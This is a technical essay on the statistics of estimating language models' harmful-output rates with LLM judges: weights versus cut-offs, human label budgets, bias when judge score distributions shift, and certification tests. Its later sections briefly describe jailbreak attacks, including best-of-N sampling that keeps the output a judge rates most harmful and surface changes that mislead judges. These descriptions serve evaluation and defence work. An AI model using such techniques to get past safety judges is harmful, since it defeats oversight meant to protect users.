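In the limit of a barely informative judge, the best threshold has an efficiency of 2/π, or 64%. Even this threshold loses as much precision as discarding more than a third of the data.

A better judge changes the ranking. Tasche calculated standard errors for maximum likelihood and for "mean matching", the estimator based on the raw mean score, with known distributions, θ = 20% and n = 100. The last column of the next table adds the standard error for the best possible cut, calculated from the same distributions.

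| Distance between means | Maximum likelihood | Mean matching | Best cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1017 | 0.1077 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.0571 | 0.0640 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.0456 | 0.0521 | 0.047 |

At a distance of 1, the raw mean is close to optimal and the best cut has an efficiency of only 69%. At a distance of 2, the two are about equal, at 82% for the cut and 80% for the raw mean. At a distance of 3, the cut is clearly more efficient, at 92% against 77%. Few scores then lie between the two groups, so counting the outputs on each side of a line loses little precision. The raw mean is still affected by the scatter of scores within each group, which at this distance has almost nothing to do with harm.

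An earlier simulation in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2019) supports the same conclusion. It compared the average lengths of 90% confidence intervals for test samples of 500 items with a true share of 20%. For a strong score (means 2.5 apart), the interval was 8.04 percentage points long with the variance-minimising cut and 7.35 with maximum likelihood. For a weak score (means 1 apart), the lengths were 18.47 and 15.05. Squaring the ratios of these lengths gives efficiencies of about 84% and 66% for the cut relative to maximum likelihood. The true efficiencies are probably a little higher, because Tasche used a conservative method for the cut's intervals. The cut with the largest J gave longer intervals than the variance-minimising cut for both scores.

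Improving the judge matters far more than the choice of estimator. Going from the weak score to the strong one halves the interval, whichever estimator the evaluator uses.

### The factor of 1.6

Tkachov gave a much larger factor, 1.6, for the loss from a cut. He remarked that this is enough to turn a three-sigma signal into a five-sigma discovery, which in particle physics is the difference between a hint and an accepted result. An inflation of 1.6 would mean an efficiency of only 39%.

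His example has a single measured quantity P between 0 and 1, with a density proportional to P. He compared the average of P with the share of events for which P is above ½. The average is 0.667 with a standard deviation of 0.236 per event, so its relative scatter is 0.354. The share is 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.433 per event, so its relative scatter is 0.577. This is 1.63 times the relative scatter of the average, which matches his figure.

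But relative scatter doesn't account for how strongly each average responds to a change in the signal share, which also affects the error on the share. Suppose P is the probability that an event is signal, and therefore the optimal weight. Two-thirds of the events are then signal. The cut at ½ has a sensitivity of 7/8 and a false-positive rate of ½, so their difference, J, is 3/8. The share estimated from the cut has a variance of (3/16) / (3/8)² = 4/3, divided by n. Tasche's formula gives the smallest variance as (2/3)² × (1/3)² / (1/18) = 8/9, also divided by n. The ratio of the variances is 1.5, so the cut makes the error √1.5, or about 1.22, times as large. Moving the cut to about 0.62 lowers this factor to 1.18.

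So in Tkachov's own example, optimal weights would turn a three-sigma signal into one of about 3.7 sigma. The gain is still useful because the cut at ½ needs 50% more events to reach the same precision. It is larger than the gain in the worked example, mainly because P varies smoothly from 0 to 1, leaving no gap between signal and background for a cut.

Gains tend to be smaller in actual physics analyses. *Measurement of the W Boson Mass and Production and Decay Properties*, a study of electron–positron collisions, estimated how often the collisions produce a pair of W bosons that both decay into quarks. After removing obvious background with a loose selection, the physicists weighted each remaining event to reflect the probability that it was signal. The weights reduced the expected statistical uncertainty on the production rate by 5%. In the worked example, replacing the cut at 4 with the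 optimal weight gives almost exactly the same reduction.

*Extraction of Azimuthal Asymmetries using Optimal Observables* (Pretz and Müller, 2018) compares counting with weighting for a different quantity, the tendency of a polarised beam to scatter more to one side than the other. The optimal weight is the cosine of the angle around the beam. Counting instead uses the number of events in a window on the left and in a matching window on the right. The paper's formulas imply that windows of ±30 degrees, which an earlier experiment had used, keep 61% of the information, while windows of about ±65 degrees keep 92%. Wider windows do worse because they add events scattered nearly straight up or down, which carry little information about the asymmetry and dilute the count. In a simulation of a million events with a uniform detector, the error was 0.0029 with near-optimal windows and 0.0028 with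 weights. As with the judge's scores, most of the available gain came from choosing a good cut.

### Antibody surveys with and without cut-offs

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how many people have had an infection. A blood test measures antibody levels, and the laboratory usually reports a positive or negative result based on a cut-off. In *Estimating the cumulative incidence of SARS-CoV-2 with imperfect serological tests*, Bouman, Riou and colleagues (2021) simulated surveys of 10,000 people with true infection rates of 1%, 4% and 8%. They applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to results from two cut-offs, one that maximised J and one with a specificity of 99%. They compared these estimates with those from a mixture model fitted by maximum likelihood directly to the antibody levels.

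The corrected cut-offs gave unbiased estimates, but these varied more than the mixture model's. The difference was largest at low infection rates and with inaccurate tests, which is consistent with the worked example. Some corrected estimates were negative, whereas the mixture model restricts rates to zero or above. That restriction partly explains why its estimates varied less near zero, and replacing negative cut-off estimates with zero could give some of the same benefit.

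The comparison also leaves out the cut-off that gives the smallest variance. Bouman and colleagues drew antibody levels from gamma distributions, so that cut-off's standard error can be calculated. Suppose 4% of people are infected and the test ranks a random infected person above a random uninfected one 94% of the time. If both distributions are known exactly, the standard error is 46% above the smallest possible with the cut-off that maximises J, 27% above it with the cut-off that has 99% specificity, and 17% above it with the best cut-off. Much of the mixture model's advantage over the first two cut-offs therefore comes from where they were placed, but 17% is still a bigger loss than the 5% in the worked example.

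In their simulations, the mixture model also needed more participants when the test was less accurate. With a true rate of 8%, it needed 1,000 participants to reach a set standard of reliability when the test ranked people correctly 97.5% of the time, and 3,000 when the test did so 90% of the time. A later paper on antibody surveys, *Correcting for Antibody Waning in Cumulative Incidence Estimation From Sequential Serosurveys*, calls cutoff-free methods beneficial for a single survey and describes a plan to extend them to repeated surveys.

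### Several outputs per prompt

All of these figures apply to independent outputs. When evaluators sample several outputs for each prompt, as they often do, some of the uncertainty comes from which prompts are in the set, and no weight can remove it.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of an evaluation score into two parts. One comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over more answers reduces it. The other comes from differences between questions, and only more questions can reduce it. Applied to a harmful-output rate with K prompts and m outputs per prompt, the split is

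variance = B/K + (V − B)/(K × m)

B measures how much the harmful-output rate varies from prompt to prompt. V is the variance of the corrected estimate from a single output, which is 0.119 for the optimal weight in the worked example and 0.132 for the cut at 4. The weight affects V but not B, because after the correction every weight gives each prompt its own true rate on average. (This assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every prompt. If it regularly misreads harmless answers to particular prompts, the between-prompt part depends on the weight as well.)

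Suppose that B is half of θ(1 − θ), so that two outputs from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5 in whether they are harmful. The total stays at 1,000 outputs.

| Design | Optimal weight | Cut at 4 | Cut at 2 | Efficiency of cut at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts × 1 output | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.79 | 90% |
| 100 prompts × 10 outputs | 1.82 | 1.86 | 2.31 | 96% |
| 20 prompts × 50 outputs | 3.58 | 3.60 | 3.85 | 99% |

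With 100 prompts, the optimal weight lowers the standard error by only 2% relative to the cut at 4. With 20 prompts, the two perform almost equally, and even the cut at 2 does fairly well. Spreading the same 1,000 outputs over more prompts lowers the standard error far more than any weight does.

A correlation of 0.5 between outputs from the same prompt seems realistic for refusals. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four open-weight models, varying the random seed and temperature. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the prompts received the same verdict all 20 times. The 112 copyright prompts had a compliance rate of 45.9%, while Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in only 5.9% of its responses overall. If both figures come from the same runs, as seems likely, copyright requests account for nearly all of the full compliance, and that concentration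 alone implies a correlation of at least 0.4.

Survey statisticians measure the effect of clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, for clusters of m outputs with correlation ρ. Dividing the number of outputs by it gives the effective sample size. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that groups of 25 related prompts with a correlation of 0.1 reduce the effective sample size to 29% of the actual number. Kaur also cites the model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 responses, but the card counts prompts. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response or the correlation between responses, and without the correlation they can't tell how much a better weight would have helped.

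Between-prompt variation counts as error only if the prompts represent a larger population. If an evaluator wants the rate on exactly these 100 prompts, the B/K term drops out, and the standard errors are 0.98 points for the optimal weight and 1.04 for the cut at 4, an efficiency of 88%. Part of the between-prompt variation also cancels when an evaluator measures the difference between two models on the same prompts, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Wang made such paired comparisons on many benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and coding, and found that variation between answers to the same question was typically larger than the remaining variation between questions. If harm evaluations behave the same way, soft weights would help more in comparing two models than in estimating the rate of one.

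## What happens when the distributions are learned from a small labelled set?

Evaluators estimate a judge's f1 and f0 by having people label some outputs and checking how the judge scored the harmful and the harmless ones. They often use transferred labels, which already exist for outputs from other models or prompt sets. Even if the stable-distribution assumption holds, so that the judge scores the tested model's outputs just as it scored the labelled ones, the labels add random error. In the worked example, estimating f1 and f0 from 100 labels of each kind more than doubles the standard error.

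### The three-part variance

The evaluator has m1 harmful and m0 harmless labelled outputs, and replaces the true class means μ1 and μ0 with the average weights in these two groups:

estimate of θ = (sample mean of w − estimated μ0) / (estimated μ1 − estimated μ0)

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, call this the ratio estimator. All three averages in it are slightly off. Write D for the true difference μ1 − μ0. For small errors, calculus gives the effect of each:

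- If the sample mean is too high by e, the estimate rises by e / D.
- If the estimated μ0 is too high by e, the estimate falls by (1 − θ)e / D.
- If the estimated μ1 is too high by e, the estimate falls by θe / D.

The three averages come from separate sets of outputs, so their errors are independent and the variances add up:

variance = [Var(w)/n + θ² Var1(w)/m1 + (1 − θ)² Var0(w)/m0] / D²

Var1(w) and Var0(w) are the variances of the weight among harmful and harmless outputs, respectively. When θ is small, an error in the harmless mean has almost its full effect on the estimate, while an error in the harmful mean has little effect. Vaz and colleagues prove the formula for any weight. For a cut, D is J, Var1 is sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) and Var0 is specificity × (1 − specificity), which gives the version Lee and colleagues use for language-model judges.

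Judging more outputs shrinks only the first term. Vaz and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, the squared error of any method shrinks no faster than one over the number of labels, however many unlabelled outputs there are.

### A hundred labels of each kind

The next table gives standard errors in percentage points for the worked example. The weights are fixed in advance, and only the class means come from the labels.

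| Weight | Known distributions, 1,000 outputs | 100 + 100 labels, 1,000 outputs | 100 + 100 labels, 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weight | 1.09 | 2.50 | 2.28 |
| Cut at 4 | 1.15 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
| Cut at 5 | 1.37 | 2.86 | 2.54 |
| Raw mean score | 1.17 | 3.00 | 2.78 |
| Cut at 3 | 1.33 | 3.61 | 3.38 |

About four fifths of the variance now comes from the labels, and nearly all of that from the harmless ones. Judging ten times as many outputs lowers the standard error of the optimal weight only from 2.50 to 2.28 points. The raw mean and the cut at 3 lose the most precision, again because of harmless outputs with middling scores.

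With this few labels, the Rogan–Gladen correction can increase the total error. The raw count at a cut of 4 has a bias of 1.35 points and a standard error of 0.77, giving a typical (root-mean-square) error of 1.55 points, compared with 2.70 for the corrected count. With 100 harmful labels, the evaluator needs about 600 harmless ones before the corrected count becomes more accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, points out that epidemiologists have known since 2003 that the correction can increase the mean squared error. The raw count is still risky. Its bias is small here only because the true rate happens to be fairly close to the point where misses and false flags cancel, which an evaluator can't know without labels.

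A weak judge makes the corrected estimate less precise, because the variance grows with 1/J². In one of Fiedler's tests, a language model marked another model's answers to biology questions. Its estimated J was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. If the interval for J includes zero, the labels aren't enough to show that the judge flags correct answers more often than wrong ones, so any correction is of little use.

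### The best weight changes

The optimal weight of the earlier sections minimises only the first of the three terms. To minimise all three together, the evaluator has to find the weights that push the two class means as far apart as possible relative to the total noise. Ronald Fisher solved this problem in 1936, and statisticians call the solution a linear discriminant. Let M be the sum of the covariance matrices of the three sets of score counts, each scaled as in the variance formula. With the weight of one level fixed at zero, the best weights for the others are

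w = M⁻¹ (f1 − f0)

For a mixture of two classes, the matrix algebra simplifies. The solution is the old optimal weight, the probability of harm, but calculated for a different assumed rate:

assumed rate = A / (A + B), where A = θ/n + θ²/m1 and B = (1 − θ)/n + (1 − θ)²/m0

With 1,000 judged outputs and a labelled set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs, the assumed rate is 0.75% instead of 5%. Rescaled to 0–1, the weights for scores 1 to 5 change from (0, 0.06, 0.20, 0.65, 1) to (0, 0.02, 0.09, 0.44, 1). The standard error falls from 2.50 to 2.43 points, which hardly justifies the extra work. If the labelled set has the same proportion of harmful outputs as the evaluation, the assumed rate equals θ and the weights don't change.

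The new weights rely even more on level 5, and level 5 is where the evaluator knows least about harmless outputs.

### Sparse score levels

Only 1% of harmless outputs score 5, so a set of 100 harmless labels contains one such output on average, and 37% of the time it contains none. Suppose that every other average is exactly right and the optimal weight is fixed. Moving one harmless output between scores 1 and 5 then shifts the estimated rate by about 1.6 points. The estimate is 6.6% with no harmless outputs at 5, 5.0% with one, and 3.4% with two.

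The problem is worse if the evaluator also has to learn the weights. If no output labelled harmless scores 5, Bayes' rule gives every output with that score a 100% probability of harm. In the worked example, about 30 of the 1,000 judged outputs score 5, and nearly a third of those are harmless.

A simple remedy is to merge sparse levels. If 4 and 5 are treated as one level, that level has three harmless labels on average and has none only 5% of the time. When the distributions are known, merging these two levels loses 5% of the information. Merging 1, 2 and 3 as well loses about another 5% and turns the soft weight into a threshold at 4, so an evaluator with few labels ends up with something close to a threshold. Lee and colleagues also advise merging rarely used categories when they extend their correction to graded verdicts.

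Tasche's 2019 simulations show that using too many levels can make estimates less accurate and their intervals less reliable. One method divided a continuous score into bins and looked for the class share that best reproduced the observed bin counts. It was tested with 100 labels, a weak score, 50 unlabelled items and a true share of 20%. Increasing the number of bins from four to eight raised the average estimate from 24% to 29% and reduced the number of intervals containing the true share from 90 out of 100, as intended, to 77.

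Fitting a smooth curve is another remedy. Tasche's maximum-likelihood estimates modelled the probability of the positive class as a two-parameter curve that rises with the score, so each label helped to estimate the curve at every score. With a strong score, 500 unlabelled items and 100 labels, the interval from the variance-minimising cut was 17% longer than the maximum-likelihood interval, compared with 9% longer when the distributions were known, so soft weights kept their advantage. But Tasche generated the data from the same kind of curve he fitted, and a real judge's scores may not follow such a curve.

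### Learning weights and class means from the same labels

Using the same labels to learn the weights and to estimate the class means adds an upward bias to the estimated harmful-output rate. Suppose that, by chance, too few harmless labels fall at level 5. The learned weight for level 5 is then too high, and the estimated harmless mean is too low because it undercounts the level that now has the most weight. Both errors raise the estimated rate. If too many harmless labels fall at level 5, the estimated rate is too low, but the learned weight is also lower, which makes this error smaller. On average, the overestimates therefore outweigh the underestimates.

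In the worked example, with 100 labels of each kind and weights built for a rate of 5%, this bias is roughly 0.9 points, so the average estimate would be almost 6% when the true rate is 5%. The total error is about 2.8 points, no better than the 2.70 points for the cut at 4. Merging levels 4 and 5 halves the bias but hardly changes the total error. With weights fixed in advance, the bias is only about 0.03 points.

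Splitting the labels removes this bias. The evaluator learns the weights from one half and the class means from the other, so a chance gap in the first half makes the weights less efficient but is unrelated to the errors in the class means. Only 50 labels of each kind then remain for the means, which raises the standard error from 2.50 to about 3.4 points even with ideal weights. Swapping the two halves and averaging the two estimates removes much of this increase. A simpler option is to take the weights from another source, such as an earlier evaluation with the same judge, and use all the labels for the class means.

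Choosing a cut is a mild form of learning weights, and it causes a similar bias. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled data from 44,503 people who had completed a depression questionnaire and a diagnostic interview. They repeatedly drew small samples, picked the cut with the largest J in each, and measured its accuracy on the same people. With samples of 100, this overstated sensitivity by 6.4 points on average, while specificity stayed within a point of its true value. The overstatement shrank as the samples grew.

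An error of this size in sensitivity would have little effect on an estimated harmful-output rate. Overstating sensitivity by 6.4 points at a cut of 4 lowers the estimate from 5% to about 4.6%, while understating specificity by one point lowers it to 3.6%.

### Dividing the labels between the classes

If the evaluator can afford a fixed number of labels, the variance is smallest when

m0 / m1 = (1 − θ) SD0 / (θ SD1)

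where SD0 and SD1 are the standard deviations of the weight among harmless and harmful outputs. In the worked example the ratio is about 7 to 1. Splitting 200 labels into 175 harmless and 25 harmful lowers the standard error from 2.50 to 2.10 points for the optimal weight and from 2.70 to 2.27 for the cut at 4.

Lee and colleagues give a version for cuts that uses only quantities the evaluator can estimate early on:

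m0 / m1 ≈ (1/flagged share − 1) × √(false-positive rate / miss rate)

They suggest using a pilot of, say, 10 labels from each class to estimate the two error rates, then dividing the total budget, pilot included, by this rule. Their derivation assumes an accurate judge, but the rule also does well in the worked example, where the judge misses 30% of harmful outputs. With the true error rates, it gives 165 harmless and 35 harmful labels and a standard error of 2.28 points.

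An evaluator has to read an output to know whether it is harmful. If 5% of the available outputs are harmful, finding 100 harmful ones means reading about 2,000, which also yields 1,900 harmless labels. Using all the labels with the optimal weight gives a standard error of 1.25 points. Discarding most of the harmless labels to balance the classes doubles that error. Reading only outputs with high judge scores finds harmful ones faster, but it distorts f1 and f0 unless the evaluator corrects for the selection.

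The labelled set can have any class balance because the estimator uses only averages within each class. Methods that predict the gold label directly from the score depend on that balance. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared one of them with the Rogan–Gladen correction. When the labelled set matched the evaluation, the direct method's intervals were nine times narrower than the correction's. When the share of positive labels in the labelled set was changed to 30% or 70%, while the true share stayed at about 51%, the direct method's estimates moved 14 points toward that share. The corrected estimates stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average.

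### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval has to account for all three parts of the variance. Tasche tested intervals that account for only the first, using a strong score, 500 unlabelled items and 100 labels. They were meant to contain the true share 90% of the time but did so in only 64% to 75% of runs, depending on the method. Bootstrapping raised this to between 91% and 95%, and widened the maximum-likelihood intervals from 7.2 to 12.1 points.

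The bootstrap draws new samples, with replacement, from the data and recalculates the estimate each time. Fiedler recommends resampling the labels and the judged outputs separately, so that the spread of the estimates reflects both sources of error. The bootstrap can't correct for a score that is missing from the labelled examples of a class, though. If no output labelled harmless has a score of 5, no resample will contain one either, and the interval is calculated as if the probability of a harmless output scoring 5 were exactly zero.

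Lee and colleagues instead use a formula that puts the three-part variance into an ordinary 95% interval. They first add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to the labels of each class, so that a judge with no observed errors isn't treated as perfect. They tested the interval on a simulated judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged answers and 100 labels of each kind. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An interval around the raw count almost never contained it, except at a few rates.

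They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots to its rivals, using votes from the website Chatbot Arena as gold labels. They repeatedly set aside a random 10% of the votes to measure the judge's errors. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. None of the seven judges they examined there was accurate enough to beat averaging the human labels. In the worked example, the same kind of interval for the cut at 4 would run from zero to just over 10%.

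### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether its harmful-output rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, give a statistical test for this. The test uses the judge's error rates to calculate the share of outputs the judge would flag for a model exactly at the limit. It subtracts a safety margin from that share and certifies the model if the judge flags a smaller share than the result. For a 5% risk of certifying a model at the limit, the margin is 1.645 standard errors. The standard error combines the same three sources of noise, with the limit in place of θ, so the margin is wider when there are fewer labels.

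In the worked example with a cut at 4, a model at a limit of 10% would have a flagged share of 9.7%. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the margin would be 1.5 points, and the model with a true rate of 5% would pass 99% of the time. With 100 labels of each kind, the margin is 3.1 points, and the same model passes only 57% of the time. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "oracle gap". They prove that, when there are many judged outputs, a test with estimated error rates always has less power than one with known rates.

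The simulations used 100 human labels, 10,000 judged outputs and a limit of 25%, with 1,000 trials per setting. Similar tests used two collections of abusive comments and a set of chatbot answers with human safety labels. False certifications stayed around the intended 5%. The judge-based test passed more safe models than a test on the human labels alone only when the judge had high sensitivity and a low false-positive rate. The judge in the worked example does not meet that standard. A test without a judge, using 200 human-labelled outputs from the tested model, would pass the 5% model about 84% of the time.

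The method controls false certifications only approximately, because the proven bound is 5% plus a term that shrinks as each class gains labels. Feng and colleagues warn that the approximation may be poor when the labelled set is extremely small, such as fewer than five labels in total, or when failures are rare, as harmful outputs usually are. They also warn against using the same labels to choose the judge and to measure its errors.

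Two examples from their appendix show how much estimates from a very small labelled set can vary. A judge checked a hate-speech classifier that was wrong 41% of the time. In one draw of 25 labelled posts, the judge wrongly flagged 9 of the classifier's 17 correct decisions. In another, it flagged none of 22 correct decisions. The first draw made the judge look so prone to false alarms that the test certified the classifier as having an error rate below 30%. The researchers picked these draws as illustrations, so the draws can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

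Prior knowledge about the judge can narrow the gap. Feng and colleagues restricted the estimated error rates to a plausible range, for example by assuming a sensitivity of at least 50%. The test then passed more safe models, especially with fewer than 50 labels. But if the judge's true error rates lie outside the range, the test can certify unsafe models more often than the stated 5%.

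## Do the score distributions stay the same from one model to another?

Every standard error so far, including the part from sampling error in the labels, relies on the stable-distribution assumption that f1 and f0 are the same in the labelled data and in the evaluation. When this assumption fails, the estimate is biased, and adding transferred labels or judged outputs does not reduce the bias. In the worked example, a change in the scores of 4% of the harmless outputs raises the estimate from 5% to about 8%, whether the method uses a threshold or soft weights.

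### What the assumption requires

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Tasche (2017) points out in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* that nobody can infer class shares from unlabelled data unless those data have some property in common with the labelled set. Here that property is the pair of score distributions. Tasche considers this assumption most appropriate when an item's class causes its features, roughly as an infection causes antibody levels. This is less clearly true of harmfulness and judge scores. Harmful content does raise the score, but length, tone and subject can affect it too, and these vary between tested models.

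The harmless distribution is particularly likely to change, because "harmless" covers flat refusals, vague answers, garbled text and near misses that sound harmful but give no real help. Suppose that 10% of harmless outputs are near misses, and that the judge flags 30% of those and none of the others. Its false-positive rate is then 3%, as with the cut at 4 in the worked example. If near misses make up 20% of another model's harmless outputs, the false-positive rate rises to 6%, even though the judge treats each kind of output the same way. A Rogan–Gladen correction that still assumes 3% then gives an estimate of 9.3% when the true rate is 5%. So f0 depends on the mix of harmless outputs the tested model produces, as well as on the judge.

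Attacks that use a judge's verdicts cause a more extreme change. In best-of-N sampling, an attacker draws many responses to slightly altered versions of a prompt and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. Suppose an attacker draws 100 responses, all harmless, and the judge's errors are independent. In the worked example, the highest score is 5 in 63% of cases and 4 in another 32%, while a truly harmful output scores 5 only 40% of the time. After this selection, harmless outputs tend to get higher scores than harmful ones, and labels on ordinary outputs give almost no information about f0.

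Both distributions also depend on the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tried 12 versions of the instructions with a single judge model. The harmful-output rate of one tested model, DeepSeek V3, ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and the rates of four of the six tested models varied by more than 13 points. Most of the variation came from rewording alone, with the structure and framing unchanged. Labels collected with one version of the instructions therefore can't be used to correct the scores from another. The rates varied by different amounts, but this doesn't prove that f1 and f0 differ between tested models, because a change in the judge's sensitivity affects the measured rate more when θ is high.

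### How large the bias is

Suppose the class means of the weight are μ1′ and μ0′ in the evaluation, while the evaluator still uses μ1 and μ0 from the labelled data. Putting both pairs into the general estimator gives

bias = [θ(μ1′ − μ1) + (1 − θ)(μ0′ − μ0)] / (μ1 − μ0)

With the threshold at 4 and a true rate of 5%, each percentage-point increase in the false-positive rate adds 1.4 points to the estimate. Sensitivity would have to fall from 70% to 51% to change the estimate by the same amount.

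The next table shows what each weight reports when f1 stays the same and f0 changes. The true rate is 5% throughout.

| Change among harmless outputs | New f0 | Optimal weight | Cut at 3 | Cut at 4 | Cut at 5 | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| General rise in scores | (0.76, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02) | 8.1% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
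| Some 3s become 4s | (0.80, 0.12, 0.03, 0.04, 0.01) | 6.5% | 5.0% | 7.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Some 1s become 3s | (0.75, 0.12, 0.10, 0.02, 0.01) | 6.6% | 11.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% |

Whether soft weights or the cut at 4 is safer depends on how the scores shift. When an output crosses the cut, it counts as a full change in the thresholded rate, but it changes the soft-weighted rate only by the difference between the weights of its old and new scores. Shifts that don't cross the cut affect only the soft-weighted rate.

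These biases are much larger than the reduction in standard error from using soft weights. With 1,000 outputs, replacing the cut at 4 with the optimal weight lowers the standard error from 1.15 to 1.09 points. If just 1.1% of harmless outputs scored 3 instead of 1, the optimal weight would have a bias of 0.36 points and the cut at 4 would have none, making their typical total errors equal. With 10,000 outputs, the optimal weight lowers the standard error by only 0.02 points, but its bias would be the same.

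An evaluator who expects f0 to change but doesn't know how could choose the weight with the smallest worst-case bias. If the weights run from 0 to 1, moving 1% of harmless outputs changes μ0 by at most one point, so the worst-case bias is smallest when μ1 − μ0 is largest. This difference is largest when the weight is 1 at every level where f1 exceeds f0 and 0 elsewhere, which is the cut with the largest J. In the example, this is the cut at 3, with a worst case of 1.2 points for every 1% of harmless outputs that move, compared with 1.4 for the cut at 4 and 1.6 for the optimal weight. This is the best argument for the largest-J rule, which did badly on variance. But the cut at 3 also does badly in two of the three cases in the table, so its good worst case is only a weak reason to choose it.

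### Judges under attack

The most unfavorable evidence on judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), which compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on the outputs of four open-weight models. The models had faced direct harmful requests and four kinds of attack. People rated 1,437 outputs as harmful and 5,205 as harmless (the paper swaps the two percentages). For one judge, JailJudge, the researchers calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random harmful output scores higher than a random harmless one. On outputs of Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for a judge that scores at random.

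These figures look worse than they would in an ordinary evaluation because of how the researchers chose outputs for labelling. They first ran another judge, StrongREJECT, on all the outputs and had people label only the ones it flagged. This removed the plain refusals, which nearly every judge gets right, and the only harmless outputs left were ones that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged.

This effect can be strong. In the worked example, the judge has an area of 0.94 under its ROC curve, but the area falls to 0.62 if people label only the outputs that the same judge scored 4 or 5. That is the extreme case, where the filter and the judge under test make identical mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, the filter would make no difference. Real judges probably lie somewhere in between, so an evaluator can't learn from the study what f0 looks like on unfiltered outputs.

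The differences between tested models are more relevant here because every model's outputs went through the same filter. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and up to 58% of Gemma 27B's. Accuracy also varied with the attack, the subject and the particular request. This is evidence that the score distributions are not stable, although the filter may have removed more easy cases for one model than for another.

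In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (June 2026), Gao tested four judges on 596 outputs from HarmBench's validation set, each labeled by three people. The HarmBench classifier had a recall (sensitivity) of 0.974. Three general language models with a short rubric had recalls of 0.06, 0.17 and 0.65. They were small models from 2024, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a current frontier model would probably do better. Gao also found that surface changes can mislead judges even when the harmful content remains, and that the general models were much easier to mislead than the classifier.

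The classifier's recall was lower in Wan and colleagues' study, where a HarmBench classifier caught only 56% of harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 0.6% of harmless ones. Gao's figures imply a false-positive rate of 16%. Using Gao's error rates to correct the classifier's raw rate of 3.2% in Wan and colleagues' data would give about −16%, compared with a human rate of 4.6%. The two studies used different annotators and criteria, and possibly different versions of the classifier, but an evaluator who borrows published error rates usually has to accept such differences.

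A similar mismatch appears within a single benchmark. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that their automated evaluator flagged 37.9% of safe responses in human-labelled data and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. But the evaluator rated only 18.65% of all responses under attack as unsafe. If it flagged hazardous responses at least as often as safe ones, it flagged at most 18.65% of the safe responses in the benchmark, less than half the rate in the labelled data. The labelled responses were presumably harder to judge than average. Maple and colleagues withhold each system's results by type of hazard, partly because any margin of error they could calculate would leave out the evaluator's own errors.

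### Evidence that the distributions are stable

The best evidence for stability between models comes from FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests how easily attackers can get round the safeguards of frontier models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) checked their automated evaluator against 600 human labels on the outputs of four models. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the evaluator missed 24.7% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the other outputs. On Grok 4.3, the rates were 23.0% and 3.0%. Timm and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's errors don't affect comparisons between models.

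The agreement is weaker than it looks. For these two models, the researchers balanced the sample between outputs that the evaluator had flagged and outputs that it hadn't. Labellers found jailbreaks in 21 of the 104 unflagged Gemini outputs and 37 of the 102 unflagged Grok outputs. If the evaluator normally flags only 10% of Gemini's outputs, 90% would be unflagged, compared with about half of the sample. Judging by the same labels, it would then miss about two thirds of Gemini's jailbreaks. Balancing on the evaluator's verdict distorts both error rates, by a different amount for each model.

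The sample is also too small to detect the differences that matter. In the worked example, a two-point difference in the false-positive rate is enough to turn 5% into 7.8%. Distinguishing a rate of 3% from one of 5% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 1,500 harmless labels per model, but Timm and colleagues had 67 for Grok and 87 for Gemini. With so few labels, failing to find a difference is very weak evidence that there is none.

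The same labels suggest that errors vary with the topic. The evaluator missed 33% of jailbreaks in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. It wrongly flagged 5 of 66 harmless outputs on chemical weapons but none of 92 on cybersecurity, a gap that is probably not due to chance alone. If someone measured the error rates on cybersecurity outputs and applied them to chemical weapons outputs, they would estimate a true harmful-output rate of 5% as about 13%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats this kind of transfer between tasks as a failure that can occur even when nobody is optimising against the judge.

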